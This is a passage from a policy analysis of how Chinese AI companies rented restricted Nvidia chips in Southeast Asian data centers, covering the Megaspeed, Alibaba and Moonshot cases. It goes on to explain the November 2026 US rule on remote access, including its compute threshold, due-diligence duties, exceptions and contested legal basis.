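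PC Gamer also writes that the racks ended up in China. This is probably a misreading, because lawyers are unlikely to have approved shipping Blackwell chips there.

The racks supply 2,304 × 24 = 55,296 chip-hours a day. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3. Even if a Blackwell chip were no faster than an H800, a startup with no Nvidia chips of its own could have trained a model of that size on the racks in 51 days. On paper a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast, which would cut the time to about three weeks.

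### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance planned a much larger rental in Malaysia. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites a Journal report that a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, would install about 500 Blackwell systems with a total of roughly 36,000 chips. Aivres was again the supplier, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion.

That is almost 16 times as many chips as INF Tech rented. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights, in

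10^26 ÷ (36,000 × 10^15) ≈ 2.8 million seconds,

or about 32 days.

Alibaba rented Nvidia chips through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed person quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total 13.3 billion US dollars, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. This total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes loans, refundable deposits, changes to earlier contracts and transfers between the company's own subsidiaries.

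The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two deposits by Apex in March 2025: $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit. INF Tech's racks cost about $3.1 million each, so each unit is probably a 72-chip rack. If so, the deposits covered (615 + 440) × 72 = 75,960 chips and were large enough to pay for the hardware, which means Alibaba seems to have financed machines that it would only rent.

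At their rated speed, 75,960 Blackwell chips equal about 190,000 H100s, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips through 2025. The real number may be much lower, because the two deposits amend the same agreement and could overlap, and Reuters couldn't establish which orders Megaspeed fulfilled or who used the machines. The rental and smuggling figures may also include some of the same chips, since Megaspeed is on Epoch's list of suspected smuggling.

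Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes a New York Times report on A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a large Chinese technology company.

### What is known and alleged about Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, which was not in itself illegal, but it is suspected of also sending chips to China.

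The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a license for any item under US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had happened.

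Megaspeed says that it complies with the export controls and that Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

Some of the evidence for diversion comes from Indonesia, where police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks, apparently still packed, but no GPUs. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an unnamed Indonesian official who said investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are hard to explain for a company that rents out GPUs, but they don't show where the GPUs went. Bloomberg's report of Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, carried by Free Malaysia Today, is more direct evidence that restricted chips reached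 China, though not that Megaspeed sent them. The records Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China.

In November 2025 Nvidia said its own checks had found everything where it should be. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

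Nvidia says it has banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025. Yet Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia that November, according to trade records that Stanciuc cites. These chips were probably most of an order that appears in the Reuters records. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed that order with Aivres in July 2025, for 249 GB300 modules at a total of $804 million. Each module has 72 chips, so the order was for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each, the same price per chip as in the trade records.

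The records also suggest that these racks were meant for Alibaba. One of Apex's agreements is a $1.1 billion supplement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop here is 10^15 operations a second.) That is exactly 249 times 180 petaflops, the rated 16-bit speed of one GB300 rack. If the match is not a coincidence, Alibaba was to rent machines that Megaspeed had ordered a month after Nvidia's ban. A chipmaker can't keep its products from a customer if it still supplies a server maker that sells to that customer. Nvidia now says it doesn't plan to sell to Aivres.

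### What is known and alleged about Moonshot AI

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good enough that American officials asked which chips the company had used to train it. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", according to Quartz (2026). He thought Moonshot had probably used them to train its models.

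These are two different accusations. Acquiring the servers would generally have required an American license, even outside China, because rules from 2023 also cover Chinese companies' purchases abroad. But renting time on someone else's GB300s in Thailand generally would not have required one. Kratsios called the chips banned, but the ban applied to selling them to Moonshot, not to letting Moonshot use them.

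*White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (Park, 2026) reported that Moonshot had not responded four days before it released K3's weights. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, which its sources said were H200s. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied that the chips were H200s but did not deny the deal. These accounts don't contradict each other, since a company can train one model on several clusters. But they all rely on unnamed sources or on an official who published no evidence.

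BIS confirmed that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were using advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). An official said talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary.

### What the renter gains and what it lacks

A Chinese firm can rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy and use them to train and run models. Renting also avoids the smugglers' markup, and the host can still get repairs from Nvidia. But the firm can't move or resell the chips, and it loses access to them if the host closes its account. The host can see how many chips the firm uses and when, though confidential computing can hide what the firm runs on them.

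Chinese companies have paid a lot to make their access more secure. Moonshot agreed to rent a cluster of B300s in Indonesia for $150 million and to pay about half in advance, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). The usual advance payment is around 15 percent. Moonshot reportedly abandoned the deal in November 2026, within days of BIS's new rule on remote access.

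Alibaba asked for collateral, and according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. If Megaspeed failed to deliver, Apex would have a claim to the equipment as well as to money. But Apex would probably need a US license to take over restricted chips, and it is now very unlikely to get one, so the pledge may be worth little to Alibaba unless someone else buys the equipment.

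A trained model is much easier to take home than the chips. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to return with the finished models, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. A ban on carrying chips across the border would not have stopped the engineers, because they carried only data.

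A renter can quickly copy a trained model out of a foreign data center. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Information, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer that in about 37 minutes, and a single large hard drive can hold it. If a host closed the account an hour after training ended, the renter could already have copied the whole model to China.

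Moonshot would still need chips to run K3, but they need not be Blackwells. It reportedly runs K3 on the slower H20s and recommends at least 64 of them for each installation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Moonshot soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Other companies could serve K3 too, because Moonshot had published the weights.

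### Did rental undo the ban?

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of letting Chinese companies get around the chip export ban despite warnings. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, she cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The Trump administration came close to agreeing with her in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical exports.

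The opposite view is that a rented chip is at least in a known place, where someone can count it and cut off its user. Egan and Heim made the general argument in 2023, but about American providers, which US law can reach directly, whereas Indosat and Megaspeed are foreign companies. In the INF Tech deal, journalists identified the chips, the building and the customer, but the US government had no clear power to order Indosat to close the account.

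Nvidia also favors wide access to its chips, but for a different reason. It argues that the United States keeps its lead by having other countries use American hardware, and it earns more if they do. The company has some power over foreign hosts because they need more of its chips. CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. But this rule limits the share of a host's GPUs that Chinese companies can rent, not the number, so a host with 72,000 chips could still rent ByteDance all 36,000 that it wanted.

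Moonshot's canceled deal is the best evidence that rented chips remain excludable. A new rule was enough to make the Chinese developer give up a cluster it badly wanted, whereas smuggled chips in Shanghai keep running whatever BIS decides. But the Megaspeed case shows that rental keeps chips excludable only if the host is honest or someone else checks its inventory. Nvidia's count was wrong by 50,000 chips, police found racks without GPUs, and new hardware arrived five months after the supposed ban.

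In one year, 36,000 chips supply about 315 million chip-hours, more than 100 times what DeepSeek reported for training V3. Even if an honest host cut the customer off at the end of that year, the customer would lose further use of the chips but keep every model it had trained. While rentals lasted, they therefore undid much of the ban for the large companies that could afford them, though the United States could end rentals more easily than it could recover smuggled chips.

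Companies that lose access will look for chips that Americans cannot withhold. Alibaba hopes that its own processors will make up for the restrictions in the long run, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware said that Chinese AI chips were still a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers had to wait several months for them.

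## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, anyone who supplies advanced American AI chips to a foreign data center needs a license from BIS if the data center will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. BIS has long been able to decide who receives a chip, but its power over someone who uses the chip from another country is much less certain. The rule therefore requires a license for supplying the chip and makes that requirement depend on the data center's customers.

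BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from other countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) BIS therefore wanted to bring the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping the hardware.

The press release also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Treasury and Commerce had disagreed over Megaspeed. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Treasury Secretary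 Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks this controversy drove the rule. The controversy may well explain the timing, but BIS had already been supporting a bill that would give it power over remote access.

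### How section 744.24 works

The central part of the rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license to send covered chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, is covered because its parent is Chinese.

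According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider each license application case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions applies. In January 2026, BIS had introduced case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China itself, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 and excludes Blackwell chips. Section 744.24 applies the same kind of review to more powerful chips too, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting Blackwell chips abroad than of buying them.

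The license requirement can also arise long after the sale. Suppose a Norwegian data center buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and needs no American license. A year later it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", so the data center needs a license before it gives the company access. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

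According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a supplier that ships chips without a license to tell the recipient that a later rental above the limit will require a license.

BIS closed some obvious ways around the rule. American export rules often exempt a foreign product if it contains only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this control has no such exemption. A company therefore can't avoid it by putting Nvidia chips in a foreign-made server. BIS can also notify a company in writing that specified shipments need a license, which removes any argument about what the company knew.

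The rule also applies to customers that "train or provide models" for covered companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Shanghai, the rental counts as access for the Shanghai firm. It is unclear how broadly "provide" applies. A developer that publishes its weights provides its model to everyone, including Chinese companies, but BIS presumably doesn't mean to require a license for that. The same rule abolished 4E091, the control on weights themselves.

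### The threshold in chips

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of each operation. BIS counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Counted this way, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A group of 757 H100s has a total TPP of 11,984,824, and adding one more raises it to 12,000,656, just over the limit. The table's TPP values for other hardware are approximate and come from the National Law Review.

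| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 |

The large rentals of 2025 and 2026 far exceeded this limit. If INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta were GB200 racks, they total 32 × 2,592,000 = 82,944,000 TPP, about seven times the limit. The 249 GB300 racks that Megaspeed ordered, apparently for Alibaba, total 968 million TPP, or 81 times the limit.

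The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export 26.9 million TPP a year to each customer without a license, more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is rough because that allowance covered shipments to any customer, while the new limit applies only to computing power available to covered companies. Under the new rule, a data center in Norway can buy 100,000 H100s without a license if it rents fewer than 758 of them to covered companies.

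TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the limit doesn't depend on how long they are rented. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s for a year and get about 6.1 million chip-hours without exceeding the limit, but renting 1,000 for a day exceeds it, even though that provides only 24,000 chip-hours. BIS could have set a limit in chip-hours, but suppliers would then have had to predict how long each rental would last, which is harder than checking the number of chips in advance.

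A developer can still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 within the limit, but slowly. With 757 chips running 18,168 chip-hours a day, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 would take about 154 days and cost roughly $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years at 400 trillion operations a second per chip, so the limit does keep the largest projects out. It also makes it hard to serve a popular model from a single foreign site. DeepSeek's service used an average of 1,814 H800s, which is more than twice the limit because H800s have about the same TPP as H100s.

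Law firms describe the total differently. WilmerHale adds up the access of all covered companies, while Katten refers to access for "a" covered company, which suggests counting each one separately. Ten Chinese startups that each rent 100 H100s from the same data center would have 15.8 million TPP together but only 1.6 million each. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney quotes BIS as referring to data centers that supply "companies", which favors adding up their access.

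### Linked data centers

The rule counts linked data centers as one, to stop a provider from staying under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. Linked data centers share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data "as a unified whole", and the link can be digital or physical.

If a provider rents a Chinese company 200 H100s at each of four sites, each site provides about 3.2 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the provider needs a license. The provider could avoid this by disconnecting the sites, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping covered customers on separate computing systems. Disconnecting the sites would hamper training, but a company running a finished model could put a complete copy at each site and lose very little.

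The same company could also rent from four unrelated providers. Each would see only its own 200 chips, and a supplier that asked one provider about its customers would not learn about the other three. If the company moved its users' requests among the four sites, BIS could perhaps argue that the sites shared a workload and were linked, but it would first have to find out that this was happening.

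### What a seller has to find out

Export rules already required sellers to know their customers, and Section 744.24 requires them to learn about their customers' customers too. A company that sells servers to a data center must obtain information about the checks the data center runs on its renters, and be able to show that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a renter. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

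If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is probably the most effective part of the rule. Sellers used to have a reason not to ask, because they might lose the sale if the data center answered honestly, but now they can also lose it if the data center doesn't answer.

Data center operators may have trouble answering even when they want to, because those that rent to resellers may not know the final users, and contracts often promise customers confidentiality. Katten advises owners, lenders, operators and suppliers to review the customers of data centers outside the United States, even in allied countries. Some providers will probably decide it is simpler to refuse Chinese customers altogether than to keep a running total of their TPP.

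False answers are harder to deal with. Alan Hsu named a false end user when he ordered H100s from Lenovo, and a data center could similarly give a false list of renters. A seller that collected convincing records and saw no warning signs would have a good defense. The data center would not, since it knew the truth, but it may be in a country where American officials have little power over it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could show that the chips were still in the building, but not who was using them.

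The records are still useful to BIS. In the Jakarta deal, nobody needed a license, so officials had no right to see the customer's name. A supplier making such a sale must now keep documents about the renter, which BIS can later compare with what it learns from informants or journalists.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Many Chinese companies were already renting more than 12 million TPP when the rule took effect. To continue, their hosts must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. The rule has applied to new shipments since November 19, although some early reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, said the rule itself would start after 90 days. Chips already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

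A host that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". The wording is vague, and WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a host would be breaking. The threat should work well on a company that wants to expand, because it needs more chips and BIS can stop suppliers from shipping them. A host that is content with its present chips has less to lose. A customer that expects to lose its access in February also has a strong incentive to finish its training runs during the 90 days, when INF Tech's 2,304 chips, for example, would supply almost 5 million chip-hours.

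### The exception for recommender systems

BIS made one exception to section 744.24. A data center can provide any amount of computing power to covered companies without a license if the companies use it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS defines such a system as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. ByteDance could use the exception to choose which videos TikTok shows its users, but not to generate videos.

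This is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on what a covered company does with the chips, and it is the hardest to check. A company can use the same GPU to recommend videos in the daytime and train a language model at night, and providers generally don't inspect customers' programs. The word "exclusively" helps somewhat, because a provider that finds a single training run on those chips doesn't have to determine its size.

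### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and can add other countries to the list.

This requirement deals mainly with smuggling. Greg Lui's alleged shipment of 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur needed no license in 2023 or 2024, and neither did a shipment to Thailand, which Hsu named as the destination on his second order. Sellers would now have to apply for a license in both cases, so BIS could examine the buyer before the chips left. But Hsu named an American user on his first order, and a smuggler who does that today still avoids the application.

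Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a license if their suppliers send BIS detailed monthly reports. This gives American cloud providers a considerable advantage over local ones. A Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to approve each purchase, while Microsoft can have its supplier report the shipment. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

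Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. Other firms don't mention it as a new restriction, probably because licenses were already required for most of the Middle East before the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster says the new rule restored those earlier requirements.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice and doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it. The firm's best evidence is that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, which it would probably not have needed if it already had the power.

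In the rule, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is fairly convincing for new shipments. American export rules have long restricted goods because of what the recipient will do with them, such as building missiles, and BIS can plausibly treat a large rental to a Chinese company as another such use.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already in a data center. When a host accepts a new customer, the hardware stays in the same room under the same owner. Before the rule, BIS's regulations already treated a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, but BIS also has to argue that renting a machine to a new customer changes the machine's use. A host could reply that it has always used its chips to sell computing power, and that BIS is regulating the sale of a service and calling it a transfer.

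BIS may be able to get most of what it wants without winning that argument. If a host ignores the rule, BIS can use its undisputed power over shipments to refuse licenses for future chips. It would need the disputed power only to punish the few hosts that never buy from American suppliers again.

### Did older rules already cover rentals?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also claims that some of the rentals were illegal all along. It bases this claim on its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule that tightened the original chip controls. That rule required a license to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The industry generally understood this to mean a company that would receive the chips. BIS now says the phrase also covers a company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote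 user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of its computing power.

The National Law Review article ridicules this reading, arguing that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned computing as a service. Two pieces of evidence support the objection. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military or weapons uses. BIS would have had little reason to warn of a possible violation if such deals were already illegal in themselves. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, also told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access.

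BIS has a stronger case for some deals than for others. Indosat reportedly bought its racks only after INF Tech had agreed to rent them, so in everyday language one could say that Indosat bought them "for" INF Tech. It is much harder to say this of a data center that bought chips for the general market and later found that one Chinese customer was using 51 percent of them.

BIS says companies that violated the older rule "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". A supplier that does so may get more lenient treatment, but it also admits to breaking a rule that its lawyers may have told it didn't apply. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "significant but contestable".

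Nvidia reportedly refuses to supply hosts that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware describes the condition as requiring 51 percent of business to come from non-Chinese companies. This test resembles BIS's reading of the older rule because both depend on a share of the data center. Section 744.24 sets an absolute amount, so the three tests can produce different results for the same data center.

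| Data center | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Nvidia's reported limit | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s, all rented to one Chinese startup | License needed | No sale | Within the limit (9.5 million TPP) |
| 1,000 H100s, with 350 rented to each of two Chinese firms | No license needed | No sale | Within the limit (11.1 million TPP) |
| 72,000 B200s, with 30,000 rented to one Chinese firm | No license needed | Sale allowed | License needed (1.08 billion TPP) |

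A limit based on shares is strictest for small data centers. Of the three, only section 744.24 would have stopped the biggest rentals regardless of the host's size.

### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip installed in a Texas data center for an American provider falls into none of these categories. The National Law Review article concludes that the rule doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a facility in the United States.

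A company in Beijing can't rent 10,000 H100s in Norway unless the host has a license, but section 744.24 doesn't stop it from renting them in Texas. In 1985, Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon objected to a similar gap for supercomputers.

The gap may be less dangerous than it looks, because American courts can reach the provider and its records. Officials can question the provider or seize its equipment without another government's help, so they can quickly exclude a Chinese customer renting chips in Texas once they know about it. But they have no regular way of finding out, because the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 never took effect.

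### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes BIS's rules, to cover foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November.

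GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expected Congress to attach more export controls to the annual defense bill in December. The Chip Security Act was added to that bill on December 3, but it deals with where chips are, not who rents them. If Congress doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed BIS's rule as an important step, so supporters of the Remote Access Security Act in Congress don't seem to see the rule as a rival to it.

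### Reactions in China and Southeast Asia

On November 17, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He meant that the United States was applying its own law to business between China and other countries. The description is accurate about jurisdiction, since a Malaysian host and a Chinese customer who sign a contract in Malaysia for computers in Malaysia still need permission from the US government.

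China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but only if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). President Trump was travelling to Shenzhen that week to meet President Xi, and neither government wanted to lose a fragile trade truce. El Espectador's *Restricciones de EE.UU. a chips de IA presentan un dilema a Xi* describes a tacit understanding behind the truce: the United States would add no new technology restrictions, and China would keep supplying critical minerals. China can cut off those minerals more easily than it can replace Nvidia's chips.

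Malaysia had started to tighten its own rules. The week before BIS acted, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. Officials could use these figures to check whether the chips are still there. For example, a site that imported 10,000 GPUs but uses only enough power for 2,000 may have moved some of them elsewhere. BIS also gave other governments a reason to cooperate by saying that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to its blacklist.

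Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent on November 17, as investors expected the rule to hurt them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that without the rule, rented data centers abroad would supply almost a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips was much higher, at about a third, but it was for the end of 2025, and the Institute's total includes rentals. If the Institute is roughly right, rentals had become a larger problem for American policy than smuggling. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may turn back to smuggled ones.
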